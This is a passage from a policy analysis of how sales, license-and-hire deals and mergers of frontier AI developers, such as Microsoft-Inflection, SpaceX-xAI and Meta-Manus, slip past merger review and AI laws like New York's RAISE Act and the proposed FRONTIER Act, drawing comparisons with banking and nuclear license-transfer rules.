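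The CMA also had to show that the two businesses together supplied at least a quarter of some product in the UK. It measured this share by visits to chatbot websites, and counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's because Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since investing in it in 2019. Inflection added less than 5 percentage points. A smaller buyer that hired the same team might therefore have escaped review, even if it was much less careful than Microsoft.

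The CMA cleared the deal on September 4, 2024, because Pi had a very small share of British visits, rivals could easily copy its features, and potential business customers didn't find Inflection's models more attractive than the alternatives. These reasons are sensible in competition law but have little to do with safety. A commercially failing developer is easy to clear as a merger target, but it may also be short of money for security and eager to sell to anyone.

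The CMA cleared the hiring more than five months after Microsoft announced it. If the CMA had objected, it would have had to separate a team that had been working at Microsoft since the spring.

### Later deals and the partnership with OpenAI

Other companies have since structured deals the same way. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which makes coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Within days another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf. If Windsurf had held a government license, Cognition would have owned the licensed company after some of the people who earned the license had left for Google.

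In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive license from Groq, a designer of chips for running AI models, reportedly for about $20 billion. Nvidia also hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff, while Groq carried on under a new chief executive. On the CMA's reasoning, hiring a core team and taking a license could well count as a merger, even though the deal would again not have appeared in a share register.

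American law makes such deals harder to notice. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before large purchases of shares or assets. Non-exclusive licenses and hiring generally do not count as purchases of assets. The agencies can still investigate a deal that needed no filing, but they have to learn about it some other way and may investigate only after the staff have moved.

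The CMA reached a different decision on Microsoft's much deeper relationship with OpenAI. It began looking into the partnership in December 2023, after Microsoft helped bring Sam Altman back as OpenAI's chief executive. In March 2025 it decided the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation, according to the notice carried by Ticker (2025). TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that the CMA saw a high level of "material influence" but not full control.

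The CMA's decision came a day after it opened its formal inquiry, and critics suspected that government pressure to promote economic growth had affected the outcome. The one-day gap is less suspicious than it sounds, because the CMA had already been working on the case for 15 months, as the law firm Macfarlanes notes in *Open and shut?*.

The case shows how merger control can miss influence that builds up slowly. The CMA normally has four months to refer a completed merger for a deeper investigation, so by 2023 it was too late to challenge the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019. It could act only if Microsoft had since gained a higher level of control. The Federal Reserve's presumptions for banks handle gradual influence better, because they count an investor's contracts as well as its votes.

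### SpaceX buys xAI

SpaceX's purchase of xAI closed on February 2, 2026. SpaceX paid in its own shares and valued xAI at $250 billion, which made the deal the largest merger on record, according to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). Elon Musk was chief executive of both companies.

People familiar with the deal told Reuters that SpaceX had used a triangular merger through two intermediary companies in Nevada and kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) describes it as a reverse triangular merger. Birch could use the same method to keep Alder and its license in existence.

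xAI's holding company did change its legal form. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors in its planned stock offering, calls it X.AI Holdings Corp. before the merger and X.AI Holdings LLC afterward. A corporation can become an LLC by converting, and the law then usually treats it as the same company. It can also merge into a new LLC, which ends the corporation's existence. If the corporation had held a training license, this technical choice could have decided whether the license survived. A license held by an operating company lower in the group would probably have been unaffected. An AI law should therefore say what happens to a license when its holder changes form, or companies will settle the question in whatever way suits them.

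### A sale without a change of control

xAI's bondholders had some protection against a new owner, because a change of control could require xAI to repay them. The sums were large. xAI had inherited $12 billion of debt when it bought the social media company X in 2025, and it had since borrowed at least $5 billion more. But the debt contracts made an exception for "permitted holders", which included Musk and his affiliates. An analyst at the research firm CreditSights, Matt Woodruff, told Reuters that SpaceX would presumably count as an affiliate. The structure of the merger removed any remaining doubt, so xAI did not have to repay the debt.

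Merger law has a similar exception. A deal of this size normally requires a filing under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, but the legal blog Consilium Law points out that the rules exempt a purchase in which the buyer and the seller are "the same person". If Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX's purchase of xAI needed no filing. He held 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes in May 2026. SpaceX's accounts also treat the merger as one between companies under common control. This is consistent with the exemption but doesn't prove that it applied, because accounting and merger rules define control differently.

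Tesla, which Musk also runs, did need clearance to convert its xAI investment into SpaceX shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). The stake was less than 1 percent of SpaceX's main class of shares. So the FTC received a filing about this small holding, but probably none about the sale of xAI, an entire frontier developer.

British financial rules on share ownership would have required SpaceX to give notice of the sale, because it became xAI's direct owner. Under a rule that covered only the person ultimately in control, the sale would not have counted as a change of ownership.

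The second approach has some merit. If Musk was fit to control xAI before the sale, he was still fit afterward, and a full review of his record would have repeated work a regulator should already have done. But a new parent company can change who has access to the weights, who pays for security and which projects come first. A short review of those points would make more sense than a full investigation or no review at all.

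### Who examined the sale

SpaceX holds billions of dollars in federal contracts, and NASA, the Defense Department and intelligence agencies have some authority to review its mergers for national security and other risks, according to KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*. Some of these contracts also require safeguards against foreign ownership and influence. SpaceX needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration for each launch and from the FCC for its satellites' radio signals. These powers concern contracts, government secrets, rockets and spectrum, and there is no public sign that any authority used the sale to examine how xAI tests its models or protects their weights.

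Regulators in Europe were already investigating X over accusations that Grok had spread sexualized fake images of real women and children. That investigation concerned what Grok did, so it did not depend on who owned xAI. SpaceX also warned investors that the EU's AI Act and new state laws on frontier developers might impose duties on its AI business.

### What the subsidiary protects

People familiar with the deal told Reuters that keeping xAI separate also protects SpaceX from xAI's legal liabilities. xAI remains liable, so a claimant could normally collect only what xAI can pay.

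Companies with enough bargaining power can negotiate around this protection. Subsidiaries of xAI lease computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. The three main leases require payments totaling about $20.2 billion. SpaceX reports that either it or one of its subsidiaries guarantees them. A guarantee from another subsidiary would be worth less than one from the parent, but either would let Valor collect from a company other than the lessee.

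A person harmed by one of xAI's models cannot ask for such a guarantee in advance. A regulator could ask on that person's behalf by approving a purchase only if the parent company promises to cover the developer's liabilities up to a stated amount.

### Meta buys Manus

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. A Chinese team founded the company and later moved its headquarters to Singapore, closing its operations in China. Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December 2025 for about $2 billion, according to Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). On January 8, China's commerce ministry said it and other departments would examine the deal.

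In March the Chinese government barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. The order was one sentence long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

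A rule about the shares of Chinese companies might not have covered this purchase, because Manus's headquarters and corporate structure had moved abroad. The Chinese government intervened despite that structure, and the law firm O'Melveny noticed that its order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to a particular legal entity. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a Beijing lawyer argues that officials saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade regulation and still considered the business Chinese in substance. He thinks they objected to losing technology, data and skilled people to an American rival. This interpretation is plausible, but the order gave no reasons.

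This approach is the opposite of the one in *Dimension*, where the U.S. Supreme Court held the Federal Reserve to the words of the statute. Judging a deal by its substance makes evasion much harder, but it also makes the law difficult for honest companies to predict, especially when officials don't have to explain their decisions. A buyer can't prepare for a political test by improving its security, and The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that observers saw the order partly as a bargaining chip before a summit between the American and Chinese presidents.

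### What foreign-investment review covers

Foreign-investment review lets a government examine purchases by foreign buyers for risks to national security. In the United States, an interagency committee called CFIUS reviews purchases that give a foreigner control of an American business. Since a 2018 law, it has also reviewed some smaller investments in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can start a review on its own initiative, impose conditions on a deal, and recommend that the President order a foreign buyer to sell. China's rules, in force since 2021, cover indirect purchases and purchases of assets as well as shares, according to Zhou. They define control to include material influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review's three stages normally take up to 105 business days in total. Neither system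 is a general test of whether a buyer would run an AI developer safely, and a domestic buyer like Birch would usually fall outside both.

The Chinese definition of control mentions both staff and technology, so it could plausibly cover a license-and-hire deal. An AI law could borrow that wording and apply it to domestic buyers as well. However, a licensing requirement for training frontier models would not cover every AI company a government cares about. Much of Manus's value, for example, reportedly lay in software that coordinates several models, which a company can build without training a frontier model.

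### Taking the companies apart

The Chinese order came about four months after the deal closed, when Meta had already built Manus's technology into its products. In June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that Meta also told its employees to stop using Manus, and that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back.

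In August, Manus said it would return to operating independently. It planned to delete the data that some users had generated since December 29, the day Meta took over, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). Those users could back up the data first and restore it two days later.

So a government can reverse the purchase of an AI company even after the deal closes, at least when it has as much power over the founders as China had here. The separation took more than three months from the order, and accounts and data were easier to separate than knowledge would be. Meta's engineers had months to learn how Manus's software worked. If Manus had been a frontier developer, they would also have had months to copy its weights.

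## What current AI laws and bills require when a developer or model is sold

No American AI statute would have let a regulator refuse Microsoft, SpaceX or Meta as a buyer. New York comes closest, with a law that from January 1, 2027 will require the largest developers to report who owns them.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* began as a 2025 bill and was amended to its present form in March 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The filings will go to an office in the Department of Financial Services,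 which also supervises New York's banks and insurers.

### Notice without approval

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, forbids large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the developer's names, offices, main owners and three contact people. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially.

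This filing requirement is a little like a license, but the office doesn't decide who may operate. Any developer that files a truthful statement and pays its share of the office's costs may operate, whoever owns it. The act sets no waiting period before a sale and no test of the buyer's honesty or competence, so the office is in about the same position as the CFTC when FTX bought LedgerX. It may be slightly worse off, because the CFTC could sometimes expect three months' warning. New York's renewal is due when the transfer happens, so the office may first learn of a buyer after it already has the weights.

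A privately held developer, or one with a privately held parent, must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the past five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50 percent or more. Birch would therefore appear on the list after buying 6 percent of a privately held Alder, but if Alder were publicly traded, Birch could buy 49 percent, enough to direct almost any publicly traded company, without appearing on it.

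This is probably because federal law already requires large shareholders of publicly traded companies to disclose their stakes to the SEC. But the office would have to look up those filings, and nothing would prompt it to check at any particular time. The act also doesn't specify which list applies to a private subsidiary of a publicly traded parent, which seems to fit both descriptions.

The act defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so splitting a stake among several holders, as BCCI did, would not legally exempt a buyer from its requirements. A buyer willing to lie could still hide the arrangement, and the act does not require the office to check.

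A more basic flaw is that a developer must renew its statement when it sells a model, but everything on the list of required contents is about the developer. If Alder sold its weights to Birch and Alder's shareholders stayed the same, its new statement could be identical to the old one and never mention Birch. The office can fix this without new legislation, because the statement must contain whatever information the office requires. It could ask for the names of anyone who buys a model and of 5 percent owners of listed companies.

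The office can fine a violator $1,000 for each day that its disclosure statement is missing or contains false information. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. If a large frontier developer fails to transmit a required document, the state attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The disclosure statement is arguably such a document, since section 1428 says its own fines are in addition to other penalties. Even the higher amounts are small compared with the prices in recent AI deals, and a buyer determined to stay hidden could treat them as a cost of the purchase.

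### A buyer that never trained anything

S. 6953-A, an early print of New York's 2025 bill, included a rule for sales of models. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, "the receiving person shall be considered the large developer". Under that rule, Birch would have taken on the duties that came with the model.

The text that takes effect in January has no such clause. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same wording, according to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York probably lost its clause when it adopted California's definitions, and there is no sign that anyone decided to exempt buyers.

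This paragraph gives a reading of the law's text, which no court has yet interpreted. If Birch has never trained a frontier model, buying Alder's weights does not make it a frontier developer, because Birch did not train the model it bought. This is true however dangerous the model is and however large Birch's revenue is. Birch can sell access to the model in New York without a risk plan or a transparency report, and it does not have to tell the state if the model causes a disaster. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk does not apply to Birch either, because it covers only frontier developers.

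If Birch had already trained a frontier model of its own, it would be a frontier developer, and most of the duties would cover the model it acquired, because they apply to a developer's "frontier models" regardless of who trained them. The exemption therefore helps only buyers that have never trained such a model. A licensing law with the same definition would create the same exemption, and its main beneficiaries would include companies that could not get a license to train.

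Alder remains a frontier developer after the sale because it trained the model. But its duty is to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, and it could reasonably argue that a model it has sold is no longer one of them. It is therefore possible that neither company would have to report an accident with the model. If Alder's revenue falls below $500 million after the sale, it stops being a large developer the following year, and the attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers.

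Buying Alder's shares has the opposite effect. Alder keeps its status, and Birch becomes an affiliate whose revenue counts toward the $500 million, so a small developer can take on a large developer's duties by being bought. If Alder merges into Birch, general corporate law would probably pass Alder's duties to Birch, though Birch could argue that having trained a model is a past fact that doesn't transfer. A well-advised buyer that wanted to avoid the duties would buy the assets instead.

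The dropped clause applied only if the seller kept none of its rights, so Alder could have avoided it by keeping a right to use the model internally. It would not have covered a non-exclusive license like the one Microsoft got from Inflection. It would also apparently have released the seller from responsibility, since the buyer became "the" large developer. A better version would make the buyer a large developer too and keep the seller responsible for what happened before the sale.

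The same early print would also have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability, and the structure would frustrate recovery. The final text omits this too. A company that keeps its AI developer in a thinly funded subsidiary, as Birch might, therefore faces only the ordinary rules on piercing the corporate veil.

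The change in the definition of an incident also matters to buyers. The early print counted a theft of model weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the final text, as in California, unauthorized access to weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If thieves copied Alder's model but had not yet hurt anyone, Alder would not have to report the theft, and Birch could buy the company without Birch or the state knowing about it.

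### Does fine-tuning bring the buyer back in?

Few buyers would leave a purchased model unchanged. Birch would probably fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behavior. Suppose Alder used 3 × 10^26 operations to train the model, and Birch uses another 2 × 10^24 to fine-tune it, less than 1 percent as many.

The argument for covering Birch starts from the definition of a frontier model. The computing power counted toward the 10^26 threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Counted this way, the adapted model is clearly over the threshold, and Birch did train it, at least in part.

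But the definition of a frontier developer adds a condition about the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". If that means the person's own use, Birch doesn't qualify, because it has used only 2 × 10^24 operations and would need 50 times as many. I find this reading more natural, since the legislature had no need to mention the person's own use if the model's total was enough. It also avoids the absurd result that a student who spent an afternoon adapting a very large open-weight model would become a frontier developer.

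If Birch planned further training of more than 10^26 operations, it would be covered from the start of that run. But fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals to help with weapons takes little computing power, well below that threshold, so the test does not cover the change to a purchased model that a regulator should worry about most.

### The penalty on "any person"

Section 1428 requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, but the fine applies if "any person develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure filed "as required by this section". The fine might still apply to Birch, because Birch is a person and deploys the model.

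Two problems weaken this argument. First, the act defines a frontier model by computing power and a large frontier developer by revenue, but it never defines a "large frontier model", a phrase that seems to combine the two. Second, the section requires a statement only from large frontier developers, so Birch can say that it was not required to make one. Courts generally read a penalty narrowly when its wording is unclear.

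Some evidence, however, suggests that the model's owner is the one who files. The paragraph on shareholders uses "such owner" three times where one would expect "such developer", which suggests that someone drafting the section, or an earlier text it was based on, had the owner in mind. The rule that a statement must be renewed when the model changes owners also makes more sense if the new owner has to file something.

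The office may adopt rules to implement the act, and it could define a large frontier model as any frontier model operated by a company with enough revenue. Birch would probably challenge such a rule with the kind of argument that defeated the Federal Reserve in *Dimension*. The office would have a somewhat better case, because it would be defining an undefined term, whereas the Federal Reserve tried to broaden one that was already defined. But even if the office won, Birch would only have to file a disclosure statement. The requirements for a risk plan, a transparency report and incident reporting would still apply only to developers.

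### Who is the provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act assigns its duties on general-purpose models to the "provider", meaning whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Because this definition depends partly on who offers the model, it gives a regulator more grounds for assigning those duties than the wording "has trained" does.

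After a share purchase, Alder is still the provider. After an asset purchase, it is less certain who the provider is. A regulator could argue that Birch took over Alder's role when it began selling the model as its own. Birch could reply that it neither developed the model nor commissioned it. If Alder had already made the model available in the EU, Birch could add that it did not place the model on the market, because the act defines that as making a model available in the EU for the first time. The act expressly makes a company the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, if the company puts its own name on a system already on the market. It has no equally clear rule for general-purpose models.

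The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are clearer about modifications. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For Alder's model, that threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as New York's, and Birch's fine-tuning would also fall far short of it. Because the EU threshold is a fraction of the original computing power, a buyer can use more computing power to modify a larger model before becoming a provider.

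### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would apply a similar disclosure rule nationwide. Its lead sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and its cosponsors include Democrats. Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

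The bill adopts New York's 5 and 50 percent thresholds for owners. It requires developers to renew their statements every year, and also by the day ownership of a model is transferred. The fine is $10,000 a day, but it applies to "a large frontier developer" rather than to any person. That wording would remove the best argument for requiring Birch to file.

The bill is more favorable to a regulator on fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model using enough computing power, and it drops the words about what the person itself has used. Because the computing total includes the original training run, a company that fine-tuned purchased weights could well be covered. That would close much of the gap for buyers, but it would also cover the student with the open-weight model. The heavier duties would still apply only to companies above certain levels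 of revenue and spending.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate appears to contain a mistake. It covers only an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", is controlled through one, or is under common control through one. Read literally, this means a parent that owns a developer's shares directly is not the developer's affiliate. The New York and California definitions cover control "directly or indirectly".

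This wording could change which developers count as large. Under the bill, a large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, counting its affiliates. Suppose Alder had revenue of $200 million and spent $800 million, and Birch, which has never trained a frontier model, spent $1 billion on AI. If Birch buys Alder through a holding company, their combined spending is $1.8 billion and Alder counts as large. If Birch buys the shares directly, only Alder's $800 million counts, so Alder falls below the threshold. A court might correct such an obvious drafting error, but relying on that would be unwise after *Dimension*. Adding the word "directly" would fix the problem.

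### Ninety days to comply

A developer has 90 days after it "first qualifies" as large to publish a risk plan, hire an auditor and file its disclosure statement. These duties don't apply to anyone until a year after the bill becomes law. The bill measures size on the first day of each month. If Birch's purchase closes on March 2 and makes Alder large, Alder qualifies on April 1 and has until June 30, 120 days after Birch took control.

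A grace period makes sense for a start-up that has grown quickly, but less so for a company that became large because a rich buyer acquired it, since the buyer chose the date and could have prepared. A large group could also start each new training run in a new subsidiary. Each subsidiary would be a separate developer that first qualifies on its own date, so on a literal reading each would get its own 90 days. Each would still have to report incidents and publish a report when it released the model, but it could finish a short training run before its risk plan was due.

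### Orders that follow the model

The bill's most useful provision for sales would let the Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order, suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, if that work or use posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates, their "successors and assigns", and anyone else who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. It would also cover versions of the model made by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model and, unless the order provided otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs.

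If Alder were under such an order and sold the model, the restriction would pass to Birch with the weights. Birch could then be penalized up to $10 million for each day it violated the order, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The order would also cover copies and derivatives of the model. None of the banking orders described earlier did this, because a bank's loans can't be copied the way a model can.

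The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not the provisional orders that precede them, which can last up to 45 days. Birch could therefore buy a model without knowing it was restricted, unless Alder disclosed the order. The bill should require sellers to disclose any order to the buyer before the sale closes.

The other gap appears if the danger is discovered after the sale. The Secretary's finding must concern a frontier developer's use of the model. If Birch is not a frontier developer and Alder no longer uses the model, it is hard to see whose use the order would restrict. The Secretary could argue that an order against Alder binds Birch as its assign, but it would be strange to issue one against Alder when it no longer uses the model.

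### Overriding state law

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from filling these gaps. Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, said in a statement released by Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill aims for uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". It would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The audit category includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk that developers obtain registration or "other approval" in connection with developing or releasing a model. That would probably cover a state license to train. It might also cover New York's section 1428, depending on whether an existing law counts as new.

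Solely for protection from state rules, the U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a developer as an entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model, unless it only deploys one. A company that owns weights it did not train would therefore have a good claim to that protection, but would escape most of the federal duties because it had trained nothing. I doubt the sponsors intended this. Using the same definition for the protection and the duties would fix it.

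### A license the bill does create

Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations, but not developers. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months would have to hire one of these organizations to assess its handling of catastrophic risk at least every six months.

A verifier's license would be worth buying because it would give access to a small market of rich customers who are legally required to buy the service. It would also make the verifier immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models it had assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct. If Birch or another AI company bought a licensed verifier, it might hope for friendlier assessments.

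Under the bill, Commerce must revoke a verifier's license if it finds that "a material change compromises the IVO's independence from the artificial intelligence industry" (IVO is the bill's abbreviation for a verifier). This is the bill's closest thing to a change-of-control rule, and it applies to verifiers, not to the companies they inspect. It is also weaker than a banking regulator's review, because Commerce acts after the purchase and considers only independence, so a dishonest buyer with no ties to the AI industry would pass.

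Commerce could, however, use the verifiers to examine a sale. It can order an extra assessment of one of these very large developers at any time to monitor "significant changes in risk", including after a substantial modification to the developer's operations. If a new owner replaced the security team, Commerce would have good reason to order one. The assessment would not stop the purchase, but it would give Commerce an expert report on the buyer within weeks or months. New York's office has no comparable way to get such a report.

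### Bills that would require permission

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538, goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that developers would need a permit to work on such systems at all, and that permit holders would have to give the department complete access to their data centers and other infrastructure.

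The prohibition covers buyers better than any of the laws above. Reason reports that nobody could "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system with any of six listed traits, including the ability to automate AI research. A company that bought the weights of such a system would possess it, and so would be covered even if another company had trained it. The word "fund" would cover a customer who paid Alder to train a banned model. But Reason argues that, by the sponsors' own description, today's leading models already have some of the listed traits, so the bill might ban the models it is meant to regulate.

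Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention what happens to a permit when its holder is sold. If the rules don't cover this either, ordinary corporate law would apply, and Birch could buy Alder and keep Alder's permit. The summary promises penalties for anyone who tries to "violate or circumvent" the bans and pauses, but buying the shares of a company with a valid permit does not obviously do either. The department would need to write a rule on new owners before it issued the first permit.

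The bill's proposed penalties include a "corporate death penalty". On its own, that could leave a company's staff free to regroup elsewhere, as Stratton Oakmont's brokers did. The bill also includes ten-year bans on individual employees, according to Wilkins. These would partly address the problem because they would follow people to a new employer.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. Democrats take control in January, but Wilkins was unsure whether the party's moderates would support the bill.

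An older Senate bill, S. 2938, would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models and fine noncompliant companies at least $1 million a day. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows no action on the bill after its referral to committee in September 2025.

In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were also negotiating a narrower bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had not published any text by mid-September.

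Whether that power still applies after a sale depends on the wording. If the government can block anyone from releasing a dangerous model, buying the weights from Alder would not help Birch avoid the restriction. But if the senators use the definition of a frontier developer from California and New York, Birch could release the model on the ground that Birch did not train it.

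## Which financial rules would work for frontier AI developers

The power to refuse a buyer is not enough by itself. Regulators could have refused BCCI's investors, FTX in Cyprus and Binance in Britain, but they approved all three. The cases differ in the route the buyer took, what brought the purchase to the regulator's attention, and what facts the regulator asked for.

| Case | Route | Trigger for review | Could the regulator refuse? | Caught | Missed |
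|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCCI and First American | Shares, through nominees | Application to buy a bank holding company | Yes | Contradictory stories, which it then accepted | Loans and side agreements kept abroad |
| Home Depot and EnerBank | Shares of an exempt bank | Change-of-control notice | Yes, but not because the buyer was a retailer | No fault in the buyer | The main objection, which lay outside the test |
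| FTX and LedgerX | Shares | Notice | No | Nothing about the owner, though other rules kept customers' money safe | The owner's fraud |
| FTX and IFS Markets, Australia | Shares | Notice after the change | No, but it could cancel the license later | Concerns about the firm, months after the sale | The owner, at the time of the sale |
| FTX and K-DNA, Cyprus | Shares | Application | Yes | Nothing | The fraud and several warning signs |
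| Polymarket and QCX | Shares | Notice | No | Nothing | The buyer's earlier penalty, which had no formal weight |
| Binance and EddieUK | Shares | Application | Yes | An opaque group structure, a year late | The same structure at the time of purchase |
| Stratton Oakmont's brokers | Staff moving to other firms | None | No | Nothing | Frauds at the firms that hired them |
| JPMorgan and Washington Mutual | Assets, plus a subsidiary's shares | Bank failure | Yes, since the FDIC was the seller | Claims against the subsidiary | Most other claims |
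| UBS and Credit Suisse | Merger | Rescue | Hardly, since the government had brokered it | Fines and repair orders, which passed to UBS | A criminal case, which a judge dismissed |
| Microsoft and Inflection | License-and-hire deal | Merger review | Yes, on competition grounds | The transfer of a working team | Safety, which was outside its remit |
| SpaceX and xAI | Merger | No AI rule | No | Nothing | Changes in access to weights and in security |
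| Meta and Manus | Purchase of the company | Foreign-investment review after closing | Yes | The purchase, which it reversed | Months of access to the technology |

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong or because the sums were large, so nobody can use them to estimate how often each rule works. Buyers who quietly withdraw from a review also leave almost no public record. The cases are better evidence of what regulators miss. When a review of a share purchase failed, the regulator usually had the legal power it needed but lacked a document, such as a lender's file or a chart of the buyer's group. When a buyer took staff or technology instead of shares, often nobody examined the buyer's fitness.

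### How an AI developer differs from a bank

Model weights are easy to copy, so the danger in a sale begins when the buyer's staff first get access to them. That may happen before the deal closes, since buyers like to inspect a company before they buy it. Banking rules focus on the closing date, which is too late for frontier AI developers.

A frontier developer also needs skilled staff and substantial computing power, and a buyer may already have one of these. If Birch owned a huge computing cluster but had a mediocre team, hiring forty of Alder's best engineers could matter more than buying half of Alder's shares. A regulator therefore has to consider both what the buyer already has and what it is acquiring.

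Some of the possible harm is irreversible, and fines and forced sales come too late to prevent it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if somebody can prevent or limit the decision beforehand.

There are also very few frontier developers. The FCA closed 1,221 change-of-control cases in a year, while an AI regulator might handle a dozen. The regulator could interview every buyer and read the lender's records, which would be too expensive to do for every purchase of a small financial adviser in Britain. But with so few developers, a failing one will have few possible buyers, and most of them will be its rivals.

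Finally, nobody has a long record showing which owners of AI developers are unsafe, whereas Egan and colleagues had one for brokers. A regulator therefore can't sensibly score buyers by predicted risk. It would do better to rely on things it can check, such as whether the buyer has lied to a regulator and how well it protects its own models.

### Nuclear license transfers

Like frontier AI, nuclear power has few operators, and its accidents can be irreversible. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses nuclear, aircraft and drug licensing as three models for approving frontier AI.

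Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids any transfer of a nuclear license without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Like the broadcasting statute, it covers indirect transfers through a change of control. It also covers any "right to utilize or produce special nuclear material", which means plutonium and certain types of uranium. A license holder therefore can't keep its plant and sell the right to use the material without the NRC's consent. An AI law that covered transfers of companies but not of model weights would lack this second protection.

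The buyer of a reactor must supply the same information about its technical and financial qualifications as a first-time applicant, according to the eCFR's *Transfer of licenses*. The NRC consents only if the buyer is qualified to hold the license. But when someone buys the company that owns the reactor, NRC staff ask the narrower question of whether the new owner would affect the existing license holder's qualifications, according to the NRC's *Procedures for Handling License Transfers* (2017).

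These reviews are common and mostly financial. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers* counts more than 115 applications between 1999 and early 2020. The NRC's *License Transfers & Mergers* explains that plant staff, procedures and policies typically don't change in a transfer. That is a good reason to keep the technical review of a reactor light, but assuming the same of Alder would be a mistake, because Birch would probably want to redirect Alder's researchers within weeks.

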